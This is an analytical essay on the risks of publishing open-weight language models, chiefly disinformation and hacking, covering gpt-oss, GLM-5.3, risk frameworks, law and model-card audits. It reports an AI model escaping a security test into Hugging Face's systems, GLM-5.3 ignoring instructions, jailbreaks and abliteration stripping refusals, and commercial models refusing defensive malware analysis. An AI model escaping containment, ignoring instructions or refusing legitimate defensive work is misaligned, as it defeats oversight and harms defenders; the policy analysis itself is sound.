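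Part of the case for releasing Grover still holds. OpenAI found that detectors trained on a small model's text did badly on a larger model's, while those trained on the larger model's text worked well on both, so defenders who have only the weaker model will fall behind. Fixed samples also show only how a model writes by default. Defenders who have the weights can fine-tune the model as an attacker might and train their detectors on the results. But when the Middlebury researchers used Grover to detect text from the extremist copies of GPT-2, it missed most of it. A generator that can detect its own text may not detect text from a different, fine-tuned model.

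### gpt-oss and fine-tuning for the worst case

After GPT-2, OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss, six years later. In July 2025 it delayed the gpt-oss release for more safety tests, in which its own researchers acted as attackers, rather than waiting as it had before to see what others would do with the model.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained a version for each field using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The biology version practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. The cybersecurity version wrote and ran code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system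 to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The researchers then compared these versions with open and closed models from OpenAI and other developers. These versions performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its risk policy treats a capability as seriously dangerous. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights on 5 August 2025.

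The comparison with o3 suggests that the model stays below a fixed danger level even after hostile retraining. The comparison with open models shows only that others had already published something about as dangerous. The first is the stronger argument for release, though it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of where danger begins. Both comparisons reflect what one well-equipped team could get out of the model in mid-2025, but other people can keep working on the same weights for years with newer training methods and better tools.

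OpenAI did not include disinformation in this test, so there is no malicious fine-tuning result to show how well gpt-oss could imitate a partisan newspaper or how much more persuasive training could make it. In the Llama experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning added almost nothing to persuasiveness, which suggests that such a test might have found little. But those experiments used other models and did not cover the languages or tasks in which gpt-oss might be unusually good. The Middlebury team had fine-tuned GPT-2 on propaganda before its full release, so in this respect OpenAI knew more about GPT-2, the weaker model, than about gpt-oss.

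Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, find OpenAI's approach sensible as far as it goes. But they object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that shifts as rivals publish new models, and against its own internal policy, with no external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Since the release, others have published hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss, removing its refusals as OpenAI expected. The number of versions doesn't show what people use them for.

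### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking. Z.ai had made it by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and deliberately rewarding it for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the model card as saying that the ability to turn those flaws into working attacks grew faster than the company had expected. The table gives Z.ai's own results, with those of Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5 as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

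| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Complete attack-development tasks | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

Z.ai called this a "staged approach to release", in a statement that traeai reproduces from a Wired story. Unlike GPT-2's stages, Z.ai's determined who could use a single model. Customers could use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers through subscriptions and an API, while the company reserved the model's most sensitive attack features for vetted security partners, who tested the model in controlled settings. The approach resembles the yellow zone in the framework that Z.ai helped Concordia AI develop. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese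 developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. Wagner's organisation works with Z.ai, but his claim is easy to check and nobody seems to have produced an earlier case.

During the pause, Z.ai evaluated the model and strengthened its protections. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that these included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledges in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that it cannot control what people do with the weights after publication.

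The company published the weights on 28 August. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, the licence allows users to run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to outside customers must pass a security review. That condition covers the largest hosting companies but not a hacker with a private copy. Hardware is a more practical obstacle for now. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running the model at 217 gigabytes.

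### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would speed up attacks. Anthropic made a more detailed case on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders would benefit too.

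Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its test still helps show how little effort misuse takes, because someone who can talk a model out of its refusals doesn't need to fine-tune it. But a better score would not have made the release safe, because users who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

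Later tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 was dangerous by the standards of open models. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its assessment of 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security firm, tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

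Supporters of open models point in part to an incident in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face's investigators first turned to commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Filters that cannot tell an attacker from a victim obstruct defence, so the incident is a good argument for giving defenders a capable model that will help them. But a vetted-access programme might provide one without publishing the weights.

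Z.ai responded that vetting favours the well connected. It argued that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have the same tools as the few organisations that closed developers select. At the launch it listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason to have open models is the danger of concentrated power, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models, though Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

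Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would not stop attackers from getting comparable models elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers only American developers. It applies less to Z.ai, because Z.ai is outside the United States and its decision changed what was publicly available.

Some also think the alarm is exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article in favour of the release, cites a July test in which the American and British government institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese open model. In 41 attack tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The test shows a wide gap between open and closed models at the time, but it is weak evidence about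 GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the underlying benchmark against Kimi K3's 32%.

### What a delay can achieve

A two-week pause gives a developer time to correct a mistake. If the partners had found that GLM-5.3 could do something far worse than expected, Z.ai could still have withheld the weights. The pause also let it watch how customers used the hosted model, fix weak refusals, and warn the owners of software in which the model had found flaws.

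Two weeks is short for most of this work. Solaiman, writing about staged release in general, observed that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Software makers need time to write a patch, and their customers need more time to install it. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, which left its testers little time to persuade the company to reconsider. OpenAI gave no firm date for the last stage of GPT-2 and said a partner's findings or signs of misuse could change the plan.

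The two-week delay was also small compared with the lead closed models already had. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, and two more weeks lengthens a gap of that size by roughly a tenth. Defenders gained much more from Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with similar attack skills, to selected organisations. Anthropic says those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Their head start lasted between four and five months, until GLM-5.3's weights came out.

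A longer pause before release increases the risk that the weights will leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days. Any partner who receives a copy of the weights could leak them. Having partners use the model on the developer's servers reduces this risk, but they cannot test the effects of fine-tuning unless the developer fine-tunes the model for them.

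Government testers could have used the time better. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai published the model, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after that model's weights. Defenders could learn from both assessments what to expect, but both came too late to inform the release decisions.

### From fake news to hacking

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over concerns that it could be used to write disinformation and other deceptive text. It tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking risks, and Z.ai gave hacking as its reason for delaying GLM-5.3. This shift in focus away from disinformation happened while propagandists were taking up language models, so a decline in misuse cannot explain it.

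Hacking is much easier to test. An attack on a practice system works or fails, so a developer can compare the number of successful attacks with that of the previous model or a rival's. The nearest equivalent for a false news story is a survey like Kreps and McCain's, which measures credibility, not harm. A company that has to justify a release will tend to look most closely at the dangers it can measure.

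The size of the latest advance in capability also matters. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score for building attacks, in a field where the leading closed developers were limiting access. Another open model that could write fluent political prose changed little by comparison. A biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's computers could also do damage that is more sudden and easier to trace than the effect of a thousand slanted articles.

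These are reasonable grounds for testing biology and hacking first, but weaker grounds for not testing disinformation at all. The Middlebury exercise needed three researchers, some collections of political texts and a few dozen outputs from each copy. A developer could also use the survey methods that Hackenburg and colleagues have since developed to test whether the fine-tuned model's writing changes anyone's mind, a step that was missing in 2019.

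## What company risk policies and laws say about disinformation

OpenAI did not test gpt-oss for disinformation, and its own rules no longer required it to. Less than four months before the release, the company had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Other developers' policies and the laws now in force differ on whether manipulation counts as a serious risk. Almost none sets a level of manipulation risk that would stop a developer from publishing weights.

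### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the risks to measure, alongside hacking and weapons. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the first version's "Critical" level for persuasion, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had also said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI would therefore have had to withhold a model whose persuasion risk was above medium.

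OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a danger has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
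- Nobody could have done the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nothing feasible could remedy it.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its Preparedness Framework. It argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society, such as standards for tracing where content comes from. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

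The evidence supports OpenAI on some of these criteria. No accepted method measures how much a change in opinion harms an election, troll factories were operating long before 2021, and corrections undid much of the effect in the conspiracy experiments. The severity criterion is harder to defend because it excludes disinformation regardless of the evidence. A covert campaign could swing an election without causing deaths or measurable economic damage.

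Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that society needs to respond to persuasion but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from acting. He objected in particular that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its lower tier for dangers that need more study. That tier includes nuclear weapons and a model's tendency to underperform deliberately in tests. He put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, one of the company's own models, and received the reply that the argument was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing", with a recommendation to restore persuasion to the research tier.

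The change matters most for open weights, because the measures OpenAI chose instead depend on control that it gives up when it publishes the weights. Under the framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new review, and OpenAI expects its testers to fine-tune a model if the weights will be public. Those provisions apply only to the tracked dangers, so the fine-tuning test, which is the one best suited to open models, doesn't cover persuasion.

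OpenAI may soon change the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it because its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Neither stated reason suggests that the new version will cover persuasion again. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 framework to Astra.

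### OpenAI's separate framework for regulators

A second, newer OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does list harmful manipulation as one of its four "systemic" risks. This category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

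OpenAI defines no tiers of capability for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It considers influence operations easier to address by monitoring a model after deployment than by testing it beforehand. For the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model), it estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and defines three tiers of capability with examples.

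The same document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. In principle, the risk of manipulation could therefore stop a release, but OpenAI has not defined what level of manipulation would be unacceptable. Its preference for monitoring is reasonable for ChatGPT, but it cannot monitor how people use an open model. If OpenAI takes the same approach to manipulation with another open model, it will release the model without a test it could have run.

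### Google DeepMind and Meta

In September 2025, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to OpenAI and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model crosses the framework's threshold if its interactions with people could systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale.

This threshold is more specific than anything in OpenAI's current policies, but it describes a different danger from the documented one. CopyCop's readers see articles that a model has rewritten rather than talking to a model themselves, and nobody has shown that those articles cause harm on a severe scale. Google also keeps its strongest Gemini models closed and publishes the smaller Gemma models, which are less likely to cross a threshold for exceptional manipulative ability. A Gemma model could still be very useful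 to a propagandist who needs thousands of passable articles.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, focuses on catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta can hold back a model because of test results in these areas, but disinformation is not one of them. Meta says it prepares for AI's effects in other domains through separate work.

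In other ways the framework suits open weights well. Meta says it applies the same standards whether a model is open, available through an API or closed. Its assessors usually test a version without safeguards, which is closer to what an attacker would end up with. Meta also promises to update the published risk report if it opens a model it first released as closed.

These commitments will soon matter, because Meta plans to release another advanced model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that the company planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta's record gives some reason to doubt that it will keep the commitments. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues point out, it published the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework. The framework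 at the time did not commit Meta to publishing an assessment, but the new version does.

### A red line for persuasion

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from China, is the only one of these policies that ties persuasion directly to withholding weights. Concordia AI wrote it with Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and the second version appeared in July 2026. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation have their own red line.

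In their open-weight framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues adopt these lines and recommend suspending or postponing a release when a model crosses a red line. They also explain that publishing a model's weights makes manipulation harder to counter. A company can attach a watermark or other label to everything a model produces on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model can leave the label off or fine-tune the model to remove one built into its weights.

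The red line has limits too. The framework is voluntary, and the only release delay Z.ai has publicly explained, that of GLM-5.3, was over hacking, not disinformation. Tse and colleagues also restrict their framework to models near the frontier in some dangerous capability, to avoid burdening others who publish models. This restriction is sensible for biological weapons, where only the strongest models are likely to help, but it would exclude the small Llama models that CopyCop probably used.

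Developers may also find the early-warning line hard to use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published by Shanghai AI Lab in July 2025, tested models using the framework's first version. Most fell into the yellow zone for persuasion, and none crossed a red line. The later advice for open weights is to stage or restrict the release of models rated yellow. If ordinary chat models already reach that zone, a developer must either restrict nearly every model or find another way to tell which ones need special care.

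### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Laws can bind developers that have no policy on manipulation. The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, goes furthest. But it exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its design and use.

A developer loses that exemption if its model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion), and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer then has to evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks, whether or not the weights are open. The Act's preamble lists negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content among the possible systemic risks, so EU law can cover disinformation,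 unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It requires signatories to examine four risks, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. This is why OpenAI's document for regulators includes manipulation. The Code also calls for signatories to set measurable tiers for each of the four risks, which OpenAI has not yet done for manipulation.

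Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open models after release, and instead encourages safeguards beforehand and clear information for those who build on the model. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk of manipulation would have to reduce it before release or keep the model off the market. Of the legal instruments considered here, the Code comes closest to blocking an open release because of disinformation. However, the developer itself judges whether a risk is unacceptable, and Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

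### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

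For example, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the kind of model CopyCop probably used, on about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A propagandist might then fine-tune the model on 10,000 news articles of about 1,000 tokens each.

| Quantity | Operations |
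|---|---|
| Level at which the EU presumes systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| Original training of the model | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| A third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 articles | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

Training the original model took about a fourteenth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so Meta would not have to assess it for manipulation unless the Commission designated it. The propagandist's fine-tuning uses about 1/500,000 of the computation that would make someone a provider. To reach that level, they would have to train on five trillion tokens, or five billion articles. People who remove a model's refusals and share the result usually use far less computation than that, so the Act places no provider duties on them for the model.

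A computation threshold depends on how much computation a change to a model uses, regardless of what the change does. Qi and colleagues needed only a few harmful examples to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, while teaching a model Swahili could take far more computation. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning like theirs would also impose legal duties on thousands of students and small firms who adapt models for harmless reasons. Many people who publish uncensored models are anonymous and could ignore those duties.

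Other parts of the EU AI Act apply to people who use a model, whatever its size. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An honest newspaper can easily comply, but a network of fake newspapers would expose its deception by doing so.

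The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this would only end official downloads.

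### China's rules for services and advice for developers

China regulates false information more strictly than the EU does, but mainly in services offered to its own public. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models and focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangers specific to advanced models. A Chinese company therefore has to control what its chatbot tells people in China, but people abroad who download its weights can run them without the service's filters.

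For open releases, China relies more on guidance. Tse and colleagues cite advice from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, that open-source developers and communities should work together more closely, strengthen the rules for disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly, and clarify who has which security obligations. TC260 also produced the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework is guidance and does not require a licence to publish weights.

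The advice is useful because it covers the communities where people share derivative models, which most company policies leave out. Platforms could act on a clear list of prohibited uses even when the original developer cannot. But while the advice recommends better rules, it doesn't specify how persuasive a model has to be before a developer should withhold it.

### The United States: from monitoring to promotion

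The US government considered restricting open weights and decided against it. President Biden ordered a study of the issue in 2023, and in July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

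The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models. Federal policy since 2025 has treated open weights mainly as a means of competing with China. The plan also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. A company that follows the revised guide would have no federal prompt to consider misinformation.

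In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have kept open-weight models from foreign governments, which run many influence operations. A developer could also have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

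The government has since used export law to restrict closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A developer could not disable weights that people had already downloaded. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. It is hard to see where a chokepoint would be for a small model that writes propaganda on a laptop.

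### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the number used to train the Llama model in the example. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Under the law, deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights does not exempt a developer.

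SB 53 does not cover disinformation. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An influence operation spread over two years and hundreds of websites would meet neither condition.

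New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. As a result, neither state has a general power to stop an open release in advance. Even these lighter laws face federal opposition, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

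### Objections from free speech and enforcement

The First Amendment gives American lawmakers a reason to avoid regulating disinformation. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court held that false statements do not lose First Amendment protection merely because they are false. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content on free-speech grounds. A law that blocked a model because people might use it to write political falsehoods would face similar objections.

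The law is less clear on whether publishing weights is itself a form of speech, and no court has settled the question. A federal appeals court decided in 2000 that computer source code is protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The comparison to weights is weaker because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read, though researchers do publish them to share results.

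The free-speech objection is also practical, because somebody has to decide which political claims are disinformation, and that judgment can change with the government. Between 2023 and 2025, American policy went from treating misinformation as a risk for AI developers to deleting the word from official guidance. A power to withhold models because of what they might generate would have passed from one administration to the next, and either could have used it against models that favoured its opponents.

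Rules about conduct avoid much of this difficulty. The US Treasury sanctioned an organisation that Russian military intelligence had funded, and it did not have to rule on CopyCop's articles to do so. A law can likewise forbid hidden foreign funding or fake identities without requiring anyone to judge whether each story is true. Such rules apply equally to text from open models, closed models and human writers. They don't prevent anyone from getting a model, and they can be enforced only after investigators have found the operation.

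The other main objection is that laws are hard to enforce. They reach large companies with offices and revenue, which are also the easiest to influence by other means. Laws have much less effect on someone who fine-tunes a model anonymously or runs a disinformation operation from Moscow. A strict rule in one country may also lead developers to release their models elsewhere. These are good reasons not to expect much from national bans, but weaker reasons not to require large developers to test for manipulation, since few developers can train leading models and most of them want to do business in Europe or the United States.

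### Who is liable for a harmful derivative

If regulators cannot stop a release, the threat of lawsuits might make developers more careful. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals, a platform hosts the modified model, and a propagandist uses it to falsely accuse a politician of a crime. The politician can sue the propagandist for defamation if the propagandist can be found. But it is largely unsettled whether the company, the stranger or the platform would also be liable.

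In the United States, a plaintiff suing the developer would generally have to show that it was careless and that this caused the harm. The developer could answer that two other people had deliberately intervened. The plaintiff could reply that this was foreseeable, and might cite the developer's own documents. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in gpt-oss's model card that attackers could fine-tune away the model's refusals. Warning the public honestly may thus make a developer easier to sue. The hosting platform would probably invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, but courts have not decided whether it covers model files.

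In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions of their models. Responsibility would have passed to the modifier only if the fine-tuning was very extensive and cost more than $10 million. Supporters of open models argued that developers can't control what strangers do with their weights, and that the requirement would in effect end open release of the models it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would not have addressed propaganda, because it dealt with mass casualties and comparable harms.

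The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. This seems to include people who make uncensored versions of models, although the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would exclude many hobbyists who share derivatives. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, which a false story usually doesn't cause. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

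Liability law handles disinformation poorly even when everyone involved is known. A slandered politician can sue, but if a million readers each become slightly more cynical, none of them can prove the loss needed to bring a claim.

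## What model cards should disclose and what audits find

A platform, court or journalist looking into a complaint about a derivative model first has to find out which model it came from and what its maker changed. The model card is the natural place to look, but researchers designed cards for a different purpose, and most makers of derivatives write little in them.

### Where model cards came from

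In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that every published model come with a record of one or two pages. They were worried about bias. Joy Buolamwini, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later work showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have known this from the documentation. Mitchell and colleagues wanted models to have something like the datasheets that makers of electronic parts publish, which show how a part performs under different conditions.

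The original model card template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), the ethics section covers data, human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and use cases.

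The proposal mostly assumes an honest user who might apply a model where it works badly. One of its sample warnings is against running a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens. With a propagandist, the model works well and the harm comes from how they use it. The card also describes a single, finished model, but people who download open weights often change them.

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which made the card a standard part of every model's page. The card is a text file with a header that software can read. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has a field for out-of-scope use, where the model's maker describes foreseeable misuse. But the template explains misuse as "used in a way it will not work for", which again describes a malfunction. The field for the base model, the one the maker fine-tuned, is optional. So is a section on testing for harm to society, where the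 suggested subjects include child safety, intimate images, privacy and violence but not disinformation.

The template is also designed for a team. It assigns the technical fields to a developer, the sections on bias and risk to someone who studies technology's effects on society, such as a lawyer or ethicist, and the rest to a project organiser. One person may take on all three roles, and a hobbyist who shares a derivative model usually has to.

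### What the law adds

The EU and California both require documentation, but little of it would show the public how someone could misuse a modified model. The EU's Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's design, size, licence, intended uses, training data, energy use and any earlier models the developer built on. Developers give the relevant parts to companies that build products on the model, and show the rest to regulators on request. The Code encourages developers to publish the form but does not require it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act generally exempts developers of open-source models from the duty to inform those companies.

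The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model, open or closed, to publish a summary of its training content, including the web domains it drew on most. That summary could show that a model was trained heavily on state media. But a propagandist who fine-tunes a model on a small scale does not become a provider, so the requirement does not cover the training that matters most here, fine-tuning for disinformation.

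California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model above the law's computation threshold, or a substantially modified version of one. The report must state the model's languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law's definition of that risk excludes disinformation. A model card containing this information meets the requirement. Chae and colleagues expect the law to miss most open-weight models because few have used that much computation.

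| Document | Who has to produce it | Public? | What it asks about misuse | What it asks about modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues' card | Nobody | Yes | Out-of-scope uses, risks and harms | Nothing specific |
| Hugging Face template | Nobody | Yes | Foreseeable misuse | Base model and uses after fine-tuning, both optional |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Providers that follow the Code, with the open-source exemption | No | Intended uses and any acceptable use policy | Earlier models the developer built on |
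| California transparency report | Developers above the computation threshold | Yes | Restrictions on use; catastrophic risks for the largest developers | A new report for a substantially modified version |

None of the four calls for developers to disclose what a hostile user could achieve by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI reported tests of this for gpt-oss, but neither the template nor California's law would have required it to.

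### What the audits found

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit and has the bleakest results. It covered all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Software found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar subjects in 64,116 of them. About 85% of those sections held no substantive information, and in 52,983 cases the maker had left the template's prompt unanswered. That left 9,668 cards with substantive information, about 2% of the total.

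Many of those cards contained copied text. When Rao and colleagues kept only one card for each distinct risk section, 2,672 were left. They suspect that people who fine-tune a well-known model often reuse its card. A copied warning may still be true, but it describes the model before fine-tuning.

They then had GPT-4o extract each risk that developers mentioned and sort it by type, after checking its work against human readers on small samples. Malicious use made up 4% of the mentions, but 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures and abuse. About a third of that 22% involved disinformation, surveillance or large-scale influence, and the rest was fraud and targeted manipulation. News reports favour striking cases, so the 22% doesn't measure how common abuse is. Still, the gap suggests that developers write mainly about what they see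 while building a model, such as bias and errors. Developers mentioned misinformation more often than malicious use, in 10% of cases, but this mostly meant a model getting facts wrong by accident.

Cards for popular models look better. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
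| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
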